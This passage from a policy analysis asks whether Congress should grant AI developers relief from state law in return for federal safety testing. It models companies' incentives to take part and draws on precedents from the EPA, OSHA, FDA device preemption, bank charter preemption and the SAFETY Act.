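Companies may also have cooperated partly because they hoped for preemption. A record of successful voluntary tests would help persuade Congress that state rules are unnecessary. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements a month before Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, when they could already expect states to try to regulate them. If Congress ruled out preemption permanently, some companies might put less effort into the partnerships. Others would probably continue because they value the government's expertise or want federal contracts.

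Meta's case comes closest to testing what a holdout would want. Meta had not signed an agreement when officials pressed it in June, but it attended the August briefing on the White House framework. If it had asked for relief from state law as a condition of joining, that would support OpenAI's argument, but its public record does not show that it did.

The institute could publish better evidence without revealing anything dangerous: the date it received access to each American model, whether the developer removed the safeguards, and how long the developer took to fix any serious flaw. The case for offering preemption in return for testing would be stronger if companies usually hand over their models only a few days before launch. It would be weaker if they already give testers several weeks and fix what the testers find, because preemption would then add much less.

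## Whether rewarding participation strengthens or weakens the tester

Developers have shared models with the institute without getting relief from state law, but Congress could still offer relief to obtain earlier or deeper access. Companies might put up with stricter tests to get that relief. But if the program's success depended on companies taking part, the institute might go easy on them.

### A model of the decision to join

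The following model is only an illustration and uses invented numbers. A company joins the testing program if R + S > C + pL, where:

- R is the value to the company of relief from state law
- S is the value of other benefits, such as classified intelligence about threats
- C is the cost of giving access, including staff time and the risk of leaks
- p is the chance that the tests produce a damaging finding
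- L is what such a finding would cost the company, for example by delaying a launch

If R is 10, S is 2, C is 3 and L is 20, joining brings in 12 and costs 3 plus 20p, so the company joins as long as p, its chance of failing, is below 0.45. Without relief, joining brings in 2 and costs at least 3, so the company stays out even if it is certain to pass.

The institute can raise p by testing harder, perhaps by spending six weeks rather than one attacking a model's safeguards. Conditional relief lets it test harder before companies refuse to join. Unconditional relief does not, because a company that gets the 10 whether or not it joins will ignore the 10 when deciding.

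Five developers have signed agreements without relief from state laws, so for them the other benefits presumably outweighed the burden of access. The table therefore includes cases in which S is 5. It counts relief only if developers must join to get it.

| Case | R | S | C | L | The company joins if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional relief | 10 | 2 | 3 | 20 | 0.45 |
| No relief, or relief for every company | 0 | 2 | 3 | 20 | It never joins |
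| Larger other benefits, no relief | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| Larger other benefits and conditional relief | 10 | 5 | 3 | 20 | 0.60 |
| Conditional relief, but joining is harder | 10 | 2 | 8 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Conditional relief, but publication makes findings costlier | 10 | 2 | 3 | 30 | 0.30 |

The value of p also depends on the developer. Under the same tests, p might be 0.05 for a careful company and 0.40 for a careless one. If the other benefits of joining were larger and there were no relief from state law, only the careful company would join. Conditional relief would bring in both, which helps if the institute can get the careless company to fix its problems. Otherwise, as opponents of the exchange fear, that company gains an exemption from state law by taking a test whose results it can ignore.

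The value of the relief, R, may be small. The American Enterprise Institute's highest estimate for another California bill implies a yearly cost of $600,000. If a damaging finding cost the company $20 million, relief worth $600,000 would raise the p that it accepts by only 0.03. For companies to accept much stricter testing, Congress would have to offer something more valuable, such as protection from future state laws or from lawsuits.

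### Rewards and entry rules in environmental programs

The model treats the cost of joining as fixed, but an agency that offers a larger reward may also make joining harder. Coglianese and Nash (2008), in *Government Clubs*, found this pattern at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which ran programs to reward companies for doing more than the law required. They compared three of the best known:

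| Program | What a company had to do | Main reward | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | Write a short letter promising to cut releases of at least one of 17 chemicals | A certificate | About 1,300 |
| Performance Track | Complete a 22-page application, have a formal environmental management system and pass a compliance check | Fewer routine inspections and lighter reporting | About 550 |
| Project XL | Negotiate an agreement with the EPA, state officials and community groups, which took 26 months on average | Waivers of particular environmental rules | About 50 |

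They then rated all 29 of the EPA's partnership programs from 2004 on how hard they were to join and how much they rewarded members. The three programs with the strictest entry rules all offered the largest rewards, while none of the easiest to join did. Stricter programs also had fewer members on average. One of them, Sustainable Futures, offered companies faster relief from chemical-testing requirements, but only three businesses had qualified after nearly three years.

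Coglianese and Nash attribute the pattern to political risk. If an agency exempts a company that later causes a disaster, officials face hostile hearings and perhaps a smaller budget, so they screen applicants more carefully. Environmental groups also criticized the EPA more strongly as it offered companies more relief. In the model, C would rise along with R. Raising C from 3 to 8 would lower the p that a company accepts from 0.45 to 0.20, undoing more than half the effect of the reward.

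The evidence is limited because the sample is small and Coglianese and Nash did not control for how many companies could have joined each program. A sun-safety program with about 13,000 schools also inflated the average membership of the easy programs. Critics of Project XL doubted that the EPA had the power to waive rules set by statute, a legal problem that Congress could avoid in a testing exchange. The institute needs only a handful of developers, so a demanding entry process could still work if each of them valued relief enough.

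Strict entry rules also failed to guarantee good members. In 2007, the EPA's inspector general found that some Performance Track members were below average for their industries on legal compliance and toxic releases. Coglianese and Nash concluded in *Performance Track's Postmortem* (2014) that nobody could show the members were top environmental performers. Members stood out most for their outreach to government and community groups. An AI developer with skilled staff in Washington could similarly look like a model partner without having safer products.

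### When the tester needs its participants

Once a company has joined and received relief from state AI laws, it can save money by giving testers less access. Suppose full access costs the company 3 units and reduced access costs 1. If the company cannot lose its relief, it gains 2 units by cutting back. If it might lose relief worth 10 units, it will keep giving full access only when the chance of losing the relief is above 20 percent. That chance would have to be above 60 percent to make the company repair a flaw at a cost of 6 units.

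The institute may also choose not to use its leverage. If companies will accept any p below 0.45, the institute could test hard and keep p at 0.40, or it could test lightly, keep p at 0.05 and be confident that no company will leave. Officials have reason to test lightly if Congress and the White House judge them by how many companies take part.

A workplace safety program shows how this can happen. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) exempts worksites from routine inspections if they join its Voluntary Protection Programs, which are meant for employers with exemplary safety systems. *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that OSHA's national office gave each region a yearly target for new sites. Membership more than doubled, from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008.

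GAO examined all 30 sites in the federally managed program where a worker was known to have died between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA let 17 of them stay in the program until their next regular review, including one with three separate fatal accidents. Five others withdrew, OSHA put five on a one-year conditional status, and it had not finished investigating the remaining three. One site kept its place in the top tier after OSHA cited it for seven serious violations related to a death.

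In 2007, 12 percent of sites in OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) had at least one three-year injury or illness rate above their industry's average, even though low rates were a central condition of membership. The following year, OSHA loosened that condition. The Labor Department's inspector general later found similar problems at 13 percent of participants, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA's VPP controls are insufficient*. OSHA's policy let sites with above-average injury rates stay in the program for up to six years.

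OSHA could expel sites, but that power is not enough if officials rarely use it. However, GAO did not test whether the growth targets caused the leniency. Poor record-keeping and a shortage of staff could also explain it, and most sites' reported figures did meet the injury standard. Those figures may understate injuries, because some employees told GAO that managers used the standard to pressure workers not to report them.

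Expelling a participant could be even harder for the institute than for OSHA, which could have removed one site and still had more than 2,000. If one of the five developers with testing agreements left, the institute would lose a fifth of its participants and perhaps its only early access to the country's most capable model.

A tester that depends on companies can still publish its findings, though. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that the British institute also relies on developers' cooperation and has no legal right to access their models. The paper still rates the institute's accountability as adequate, partly because the institute publishes evaluation reports and makes its testing software freely available.

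Tying exemption from state laws to the tests could also make companies less open with the testers. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) acknowledges the danger of regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the companies it oversees, but argues that institutes can collaborate better with companies if other agencies do the regulating. If the institute's findings could end a developer's exemption, the developer's lawyers might want to check everything its engineers told the testers. Congress could have another official decide on the exemption, based only on whether the company gave full access. That would protect candor, but a company could then keep its exemption even if its model did very badly on the tests.

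The White House might also use the reward for its own purposes, even if the institute were protected from industry. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House's growing control of the institute has already raised concerns about the testers' independence. If White House officials could influence who kept an exemption, they could favor a friendly company or threaten one that had criticized the president.

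### Who writes the tests

Besides supplying the models, companies employ most of the people who know how to test them and hold much of the data that testers need. In a critique of OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, Khan argues that this gives developers more lasting influence than the wording of a statute. Khan says that whoever defines the benchmark "defines what counts as dangerous", and that a neutral law based on industry-written benchmarks is in effect an industry regime.

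For example, Congress might require extra safeguards for any model that gives novices "substantial" help with making a pathogen. The institute would have to design a test for "substantial" help. It could recruit untrained volunteers and compare how many complete a laboratory task with and without the model. If 10 percent succeed without the model and 25 percent succeed with it, the model would need the safeguards under a threshold of 20 percent but not under one of 30 percent. A developer that persuaded the institute to choose 30 percent could therefore avoid the safeguards without any change to the law's text.

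OpenAI proposed in the blueprint that the institute work with developers, academics and other governments on ways to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development. Developers would share their own measurements with the institute, and outside assessors would periodically check them. The institute would formally write the methods, but Khan warns that industry would still shape their substance. Companies have a clear motive to do so, because, as *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) explains, a company that designs its own evaluations can make them look rigorous while keeping them fairly easy to pass.

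Excluding companies would also produce bad tests, because they have much of the relevant expertise. Khan accepts that some industry input is unavoidable and worries more about how it enters. A weak test from the institute could do more harm than a company's own weak test, because people would trust the institute's test as the government's judgment.

Hiring raises the same difficulty. OpenAI wants AI researchers and engineers to serve temporary "tours of duty" in government. Khan agrees that a credible tester must hire people who have worked at leading AI companies. However, Khan notes that the blueprint has none of the usual protections against a revolving door, such as recusal rules to keep a former OpenAI engineer from judging OpenAI's models, or a cooling-off period before officials can join a company whose models they tested. But a long cooling-off period would make it harder to recruit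 people who could earn far more in industry.

Shared opinions can weaken testing even without a financial conflict. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe a small pool of evaluators who overlap heavily with company staff and often move in the same social and professional circles. They warn that evaluators who share the companies' ideas about which risks matter may fail to look for others. They recommend broader teams and regular tests of evaluators' skills, some disguised as ordinary work.

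### Design choices that decide the outcome

Whether the reward strengthens the institute depends largely on whether companies can lose it. Because officials may hesitate to expel a major developer, Congress could make some penalties automatic. For instance, a company's exemption could lapse if the company did not give the institute a safeguard-free version of a new model at least 30 days before release. Smaller penalties, such as suspending the exemption for a single model, would also be easier to use than expulsion.

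The federal-equivalence clauses in the three state frontier laws already offer relief that companies can lose, because a developer that breaks the approved federal standard also violates state law. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), Illinois's clause covers safety framework and audit duties as well as incident reports. A state therefore doesn't need a federal tester to withdraw the benefit.

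Publishing results would make it harder for the institute to hide leniency. It would also make a bad finding more damaging to a company, which is why p falls to 0.30 in the last row of the table. Conditional relief could compensate companies for that damage. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and the oversight body, and publishing what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limitations. They would also let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company could not get a clean result by withholding information.

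It also matters who pays the tester. Congress funds the institute, but private auditors are usually paid by the companies they assess. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies in the White House accord are to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Kalkar and colleagues compare such arrangements with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if they disliked the result.

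A simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) offers weaker evidence of this kind of capture. A fictional company with early access to an evaluator's scoring gained about eight percentage points of market share and spent a slightly smaller share of its resources on safety. But it gained mainly because it could submit more entries to a leaderboard, and the effect on market concentration reversed in a simpler version of the simulation.

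Kalkar and colleagues would make every covered company pay into a common fund. A separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators, so no company could switch evaluators. Khan questions whether private evaluators are necessary when there are only about five leading developers, since government staff could assess the developers directly and might be harder to capture.

Public money would not fully solve the problem, because OSHA was funded by Congress and still pursued growth targets. Congress could judge the institute by how much access it obtained and how many serious flaws companies fixed, rather than by the number of participants.

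Khan would require the public institute to publish its methods, have them independently validated and write the final version itself, so that companies do not control the tests. When the methods determine binding duties, the institute would also have to invite public comment and give reasons for any change. Companies could still suggest a threshold, but everyone else could see the suggestion and dispute it. The institute could keep the test questions secret so that developers could not train their models to pass.

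An expiry date would help if all this failed. Khan notes that preemption is among the hardest parts of a law to revisit. A limit like the three years in the Great American AI Act draft would require companies to persuade Congress to renew their exemption, rather than leaving their critics to persuade Congress to end it.

A shorter exemption is worth less to companies, so R would fall and the institute could not be quite as strict. Both the institute and the companies would also want the program to look successful as the deadline approached. Congress could therefore ask GAO to examine the test records in the final year, as it did with OSHA's program, before voting on whether to renew.

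## Earlier US exchanges of federal review for relief from state law

Supporters of exchanging federal testing for relief from state law expect the relief to attract companies, while opponents expect the public to lose protection. The federal government has already offered similar relief to makers of medical devices, banks and sellers of anti-terrorism technology, so both predictions can be compared with what happened in those cases.

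### Medical devices

Before 1976, the federal government left the regulation of new medical devices largely to the states. Thirteen states had device statutes by then, and California required its own approval before sale. Congress acted after the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, caused serious infections and several deaths. The 1976 law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over devices and barred states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal requirements for a device.

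A high-risk device can reach the market through either premarket approval or 510(k) clearance. For premarket approval, the maker must give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. For 510(k) clearance, the maker need only show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one that was on the market before 1976 and has not had a full review. FDA staff spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application for premarket approval and 20 hours on each 510(k) submission.

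In 1982, the FDA cleared a Medtronic pacemaker lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart, through the 510(k) process. Lora Lohr received a pacemaker with one of these leads in 1987. It failed three years later, and she needed emergency surgery. When she sued under Florida law, Medtronic argued that federal law preempted her claims.

The Supreme Court disagreed in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996). It said the 510(k) process is "focused on equivalence, not safety", so a new device may be as dangerous as the old one it resembles. The FDA had told Medtronic that the clearance letter did not "in any way denote official FDA approval". The agency had not required the lead to take any particular form, so Florida's rules on negligent design did not conflict with any federal design requirement. Federal rules on manufacturing and labeling did apply to the lead, but they covered nearly all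 devices and were too general to preempt Lohr's other claims.

The Court reached the opposite result for a device with premarket approval. Charles Riegel's doctor inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter in his artery to ten atmospheres, above the labeled limit of eight, and the balloon burst. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the Court held 8–1 that federal approval barred claims that the catheter's design and label were unsafe. The FDA had examined that particular device, weighed its benefits against its risks, and required Medtronic to make it almost exactly as approved, so a jury that found the design defective would be imposing a different requirement.

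A company can lose this protection. The FDA must withdraw approval if it finds a device unsafe when used as labeled. States can also let patients sue a maker that broke the FDA's rules, because such a claim adds nothing to the federal requirements.

#### Testing without a pass mark

The AI institute's testing agreements are closer to 510(k) clearance than to premarket approval, but weaker than both, because the institute, unlike the FDA, cannot keep a product off the market. A test that only measures what a model can do does not require the developer to build or protect the model in any particular way. If Congress copied the wording of the device law, a developer with a testing agreement would probably still have to obey California's SB 53.

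In both cases the Court was interpreting a statute, and it set no constitutional minimum for how thorough a federal review must be, so Congress could write a broader law that exempts every certified developer from state law, however easy the test. But if the new law's wording were unclear, *Lohr* would help states argue that a light review displaces little state law.

Requiring a passing score on federal tests would give developers a stronger claim to relief from state law, but it could also slow them down. A device maker needs the FDA's permission before making any change that affects an approved device's safety or effectiveness. Under a similar rule, OpenAI might have had to wait for permission before fixing ChatGPT Agent, leaving users exposed. An AI statute could let developers strengthen safeguards immediately and report the change afterward.

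Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the *Riegel* opinion, worried that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped, and so might demand a safer catheter that works less well. This concern applies poorly to the state frontier laws, since publishing a safety framework does not make a model less useful. It is more relevant to lawsuits over a model's behavior, which the "liability protections" in OpenAI's 2025 offer might have covered.

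Relief from lawsuits has a greater drawback, however, because a patient like Riegel could recover nothing for a design that turned out to be dangerous if the maker had followed the FDA's rules. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected in her dissent that Congress had created no federal compensation for people injured by approved devices. She quoted a former FDA chief counsel, who had written that even the most thorough regulation may miss a product's problems.

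#### Timing and capacity

Under the device law, a state rule is usually preempted only where the FDA has set a relevant federal requirement. This avoids the gap between state and federal duties that the FRONTIER Act could create. Congress also let the FDA exempt state rules from preemption if they were stricter than the federal ones or were needed because of local conditions. By 1995 the agency had granted 22 exemptions, all for state rules on the sale of hearing aids.

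The FDA's record on capacity is less encouraging. Congress expected the agency to complete full reviews fairly quickly, but it could not keep up. By 1983, nearly 1,000 of about 1,100 new high-risk devices had reached the market through the 510(k) process. Twenty years after Congress acted, the FDA had not started full reviews of the types of pacemaker that predated the law. In 2005, it cleared 3,148 devices of all kinds through 510(k) and gave premarket approval to 32.

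The AI institute has a small budget and would face the same pressure if Congress asked it for thorough reviews. Officials might add a quicker test to clear the backlog, and most developers might then choose that test for their models. Under *Lohr*, a device maker that takes the quick route can still be sued over the device's design. Congress could similarly limit relief from state AI laws to models that pass the full review.

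These cases cannot show whether relief from state law attracts volunteers, because device makers have to go through the FDA. The opinions also don't address whether patients were safer afterward; they explain how judges read a preemption clause. A faulty catheter usually injures one person, who may be able to sue, while the state frontier AI laws are meant to prevent disasters with more victims than a company could compensate.

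### National bank charters

An American bank can get its charter from a state or the federal government. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury Department, charters and supervises national banks. Fees from those banks provide most of its funding, so its income rises when a state bank converts to a national charter and falls when a national bank gives one up.

In 1999, North Carolina passed the first state law against predatory mortgage lending, and many states followed. These laws restricted practices such as charging penalties for early repayment, requiring large final payments, and lending without checking whether the borrower could repay. In August 2003, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) declared that Georgia's law did not apply to National City Bank or its subsidiaries. A broader OCC rule, effective February 12, 2004, exempted all national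 banks and their operating subsidiaries from most state laws on mortgage credit.

Banks did not have to show that their loans were safe before receiving this relief. The OCC still examined banks and could issue orders and sanctions, but it addressed borrowers' ability to repay partly through nonbinding guidelines. *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) describes the federal system as less strict and less transparent than the state laws it displaced.

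JPMorgan Chase and HSBC switched to national charters after the rule. National banks also bought independent mortgage companies, which brought those lenders under the exemption. Relief from state law may not have been the main reason for the switches, since a bank that operates in many states has other reasons to want a single charter. But the Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, reported that national banks' share of subprime lending rose from 9 to 20 percent between 2004 and 2007 in states that had previously held them to stricter laws.

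#### The effect on mortgage defaults

Ding and colleagues tested whether the rule made loans riskier. They studied about 1.1 million nonprime mortgages that lenders had issued from 2002 through 2006 and sold to private investors. They recorded which loans fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008.

The researchers compared national banks' loans in states with and without strong lending laws, before and after the 2004 rule. To account for changes across the whole mortgage market, they used independent mortgage companies, which had to obey state law throughout, as a benchmark. They attributed any extra deterioration in national banks' loans to preemption, after adjusting for credit scores, house prices, unemployment and other influences on default.

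The effect was clearest in fixed-rate refinancing. Before the rule, the odds of serious delinquency on a national bank's loan were 35 percent lower in states with strong laws than in other states. Afterward they were only 14 percent lower. The ratio of the odds therefore rose by about 32 percent, from about 0.65 to 0.86. The researchers' results imply that the same ratio rose by about 10 percent for independent companies. They estimated that preemption raised the odds of serious delinquency by 20 percent (1.32 / 1.10 = 1.20). That would raise a 12 percent chance of serious delinquency to about 14 percent.

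National banks also made more fixed-rate refinancing loans with risky features. Their odds of making such a loan in states with strong laws, relative to other states, rose by about half between 2002–2003 and 2005–2006, compared with 18 percent for independent companies. This comparison does not adjust for differences between borrowers, but it suggests how preemption could have led to more defaults.

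The study found little or no effect on other loans. For adjustable-rate refinancing, the estimated increase was 1.2 percent for loans made in 2004 and zero for later ones. National banks' home-purchase loans did as well as the benchmark or slightly better. Ding and colleagues had expected a weaker effect on home-purchase loans because state laws placed fewer limits on them. That difference in state law does not explain the result for adjustable-rate refinancing, where borrowers fell seriously behind about twice as often as on fixed-rate refinancing.

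The study is evidence that state law had added some protection on top of federal supervision, at least for one type of loan. It does not show that federal supervision was worse than state regulation, because national banks' loans remained less likely to default than those of independent companies after the rule.

The sample excludes loans that banks kept on their own books and loans that had ended before December 2006, and nearly a quarter of its loans were in California. The method assumes that the gap between the two groups of lenders would have stayed constant without preemption. The research later appeared in an academic journal as *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (2012). According to *2009 Report* (2016), a program for state attorneys general funded an earlier descriptive report by three of the same researchers. Attorneys general have an interest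 in preserving state law.

Critics of preemption have gone further and blamed federal regulation for the subprime crisis. *A Defense of the Doctrine of Preemption* (2024) cites a 2010 article by Mason and colleagues that lists this claim among critics' three main arguments. A 20 percent increase in the odds of default on one type of loan is far too narrow a finding to support the claim.

#### The 2010 retreat and its lessons for AI

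Congress narrowed the exemption in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Under the act, a state consumer finance law is generally preempted only if it discriminates against national banks or significantly interferes with their powers. The OCC must judge state laws case by case, on substantial evidence. Subsidiaries no longer share their parent bank's exemption. Courts were still working out the test in 2024, when the Supreme Court told a lower court in *Cantero v. Bank of America* to reconsider whether New York could require banks to pay interest on mortgage escrow accounts.

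A bank stayed exempt from state lending laws for as long as it kept its charter, even though the OCC could punish it for careless lending. An AI developer would be in a similar position if signing a testing agreement were enough to exempt it from state AI laws. Congress corrected the bank rule only after six years and a financial crisis, which strengthens the case for giving any AI exemption an expiry date.

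The purchases of mortgage companies suggest that, if a certificate covered a whole company, a developer that held one could buy a smaller laboratory and bring its untested models under the exemption. Certificates for individual models would prevent this.

Unlike the OCC, which depends on fees, the institute gets its money from Congress and has no rival offering the same relief. The private oversight body that Google proposed in June 2026 is a closer comparison because industry would fund it. Defaults still rose in part of the market even though the OCC had far more power than the institute, including the power to sanction banks.

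Mortgage defaults are also common enough that researchers could study them by comparing more than a million mortgages within a few years of the rule. An AI law meant to prevent rare catastrophes, by contrast, could become much weaker without any visible change in the number of accidents. However, losing a disclosure law such as SB 53 might make less difference than losing the state lending laws, which restricted risky products directly.

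### The SAFETY Act

The SAFETY Act of 2002 is the closest precedent for OpenAI's offer, because companies volunteer for federal review and receive legal protection in return. Congress passed it after the September 11 attacks to encourage companies to develop and sell anti-terrorism technology. "Technology" includes services, so a stadium's security program can qualify as well as a scanner. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) offers two levels of protection, both limited to claims that arise from an act of terrorism:

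- **Designation** limits the seller's liability to the amount of insurance that DHS requires it to carry. Claims must go to federal court, which cannot award punitive damages.
- **Certification** adds a presumption that the seller can use a defense available to government contractors. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, an injured person can overcome that presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct in giving information to DHS.

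The act displaces only part of state law. The federal court still applies the law of the state where the attack happened, except where it conflicts with federal law.

#### What the review involves

When DHS decides whether to designate a technology, it considers evidence that the technology works, the size of the seller's potential liability, the danger to the public if nobody deploys it, and whether the seller would probably hold it back without protection. Before certifying a technology, DHS must review its design and decide whether it will perform as intended, meet the seller's specifications and be safe to use.

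The seller carries out the safety and hazard analyses for certification and submits them to DHS. According to DHS's *FAQs*, the office that runs the program accepts no samples of the technology and has adopted no standards for evaluating it. The office usually decides within 90 days of starting an evaluation. DHS warns companies that approval is not an endorsement. The FDA gave Medtronic a similar warning, and the Supreme Court cited it as a reason not to displace state law. Under the SAFETY Act, a company can get relief without an endorsement because Congress expressly provided for that relief.

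The AI institute's work is more hands-on, since its own staff attack the models and safeguards. But if Congress offered many developers relief from state law without funding more testers, the institute might also come to rely on companies' documents.

An AI law could usefully have the institute consider whether a seller needs protection. Developers that already share models would struggle to show that they would refuse to do so without relief, so the institute could require them to offer something new in return.

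#### How many companies volunteered

The program started slowly. DHS had expected 1,000 applications, but by May 2004 it had received 19 full applications and approved none, according to Crowell & Moring's *Safety Act Red Tape Wins The First Round* (2004). The chairmen of three congressional committees complained of "administrative red tape". By July 2005, DHS had received 106 full applications and 218 preliminary ones, according to Route Fifty's *Caught in the act* (2005).

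FCW's *DHS approved 65 technologies under Safety Act* (2009) put total approvals at 240 by the end of 2008, and HSToday reported more than 1,000 after 15 years of approvals. These totals leave out refusals, so they do not show how demanding the review was. The program was still active in May 2026, when DHS approved the security program at Petco Park, a baseball stadium in San Diego.

Supporters of an AI exchange can fairly cite this record as evidence that legal protection attracts volunteers. It is weaker evidence that protection changes what companies do, since a baseball stadium, for example, needs security whether or not Congress limits its liability.

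#### The MGM lawsuits

On October 1, 2017, a gunman in the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas fired on a concert below, killing 58 people and wounding hundreds more. Thousands of victims threatened to sue MGM Resorts, the hotel's owner, over its security. In July 2018, MGM sued hundreds of victims, asking federal courts to declare that it was not liable.

MGM had no SAFETY Act protection in its own name and relied on the designation of its security contractor, Contemporary Services Corporation (Pashkoff 2018, *MGM Asserts the Las Vegas Shooting Was an Act of Terrorism*). The courts would have had to decide whether the protection extended to the contractor's customer and whether the shooting was an act of terrorism. In ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law to sue Las Vegas mass shooting victims*, Brian Finch, a Washington lawyer, called the suits the act's first test and said he thought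 MGM was wrong.

The courts never answered that question. In 2020 a judge approved an $800 million settlement, of which insurers were to pay $751 million, according to JURIST's *MGM Resorts reach settlement with Las Vegas shooting victims* (2020). MGM then dropped its suits. According to an analysis on JD Supra written shortly afterward, there was no other known case in which a company had used the act as a defense.

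By then, companies had sought this protection for more than 15 years, but no court had ruled on how far it reached. AI developers might likewise join a testing program before anyone had settled the limits of the relief it offered. If a statute used a phrase as vague as OpenAI's "liability protections", victims and developers might not learn what it meant until after a disaster.

#### When protection ends

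SAFETY Act protection expires, and a company that wants to keep it must apply for renewal. The Petco Park approval, for example, lasts five years, according to DHS's *Approved Technologies*. Renewal gives DHS a regular chance to reconsider protection without having to expel a company. In July 2025, two senators introduced the *Extending Anti-Terrorism Protections Act of 2025*, which would let DHS extend protection temporarily. Five years would be far too long for an AI model, since a developer may replace it within months.

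The act also differs from the AI proposals in the relief it offers. It limits lawsuits after an attack, but a protected stadium must still follow state fire codes, whereas OpenAI wanted relief from state rules that apply before anything goes wrong. The act also covers products meant to reduce the danger from terrorists, while a frontier model may itself be the source of the danger.

### The cases compared

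In all three cases, federal officials had more power than OpenAI's 2025 offer would have given the institute. The FDA could reject a device, the OCC could sanction a bank, and DHS could refuse an application. None of the programs gave companies relief just for letting officials run tests.

| Case | What officials reviewed | Could relief end? | What happened | Where the comparison with AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
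| Medical devices, 510(k) clearance | Whether a device was equivalent to an older one | There was no relief from the design claims in *Lohr* | It became the main route to market, and makers remained open to such claims | Review is compulsory, and the FDA can refuse clearance |
| Medical devices, premarket approval | Whether a particular device was safe and effective | Yes, the FDA could withdraw approval | *Riegel* barred most claims that an approved design was unsafe | Review is compulsory, and approved devices change less often than AI models |
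| National bank charters | The bank and its operations, with no test of loan safety as a condition of relief | Not while the bank kept its charter, until Congress narrowed the exemption for all banks in 2010 | Default risk rose for fixed-rate refinancing, with little or no effect on other loans | The OCC depended on fees but could sanction banks, and defaults are easier to count than AI catastrophes |
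| SAFETY Act | The seller's documents on effectiveness, design and safety | Yes, approvals expire unless DHS renews them | DHS approved more than 1,000 technologies, and MGM settled before a court ruled on the protection | It limits lawsuits after terrorist attacks and leaves state safety rules in place |
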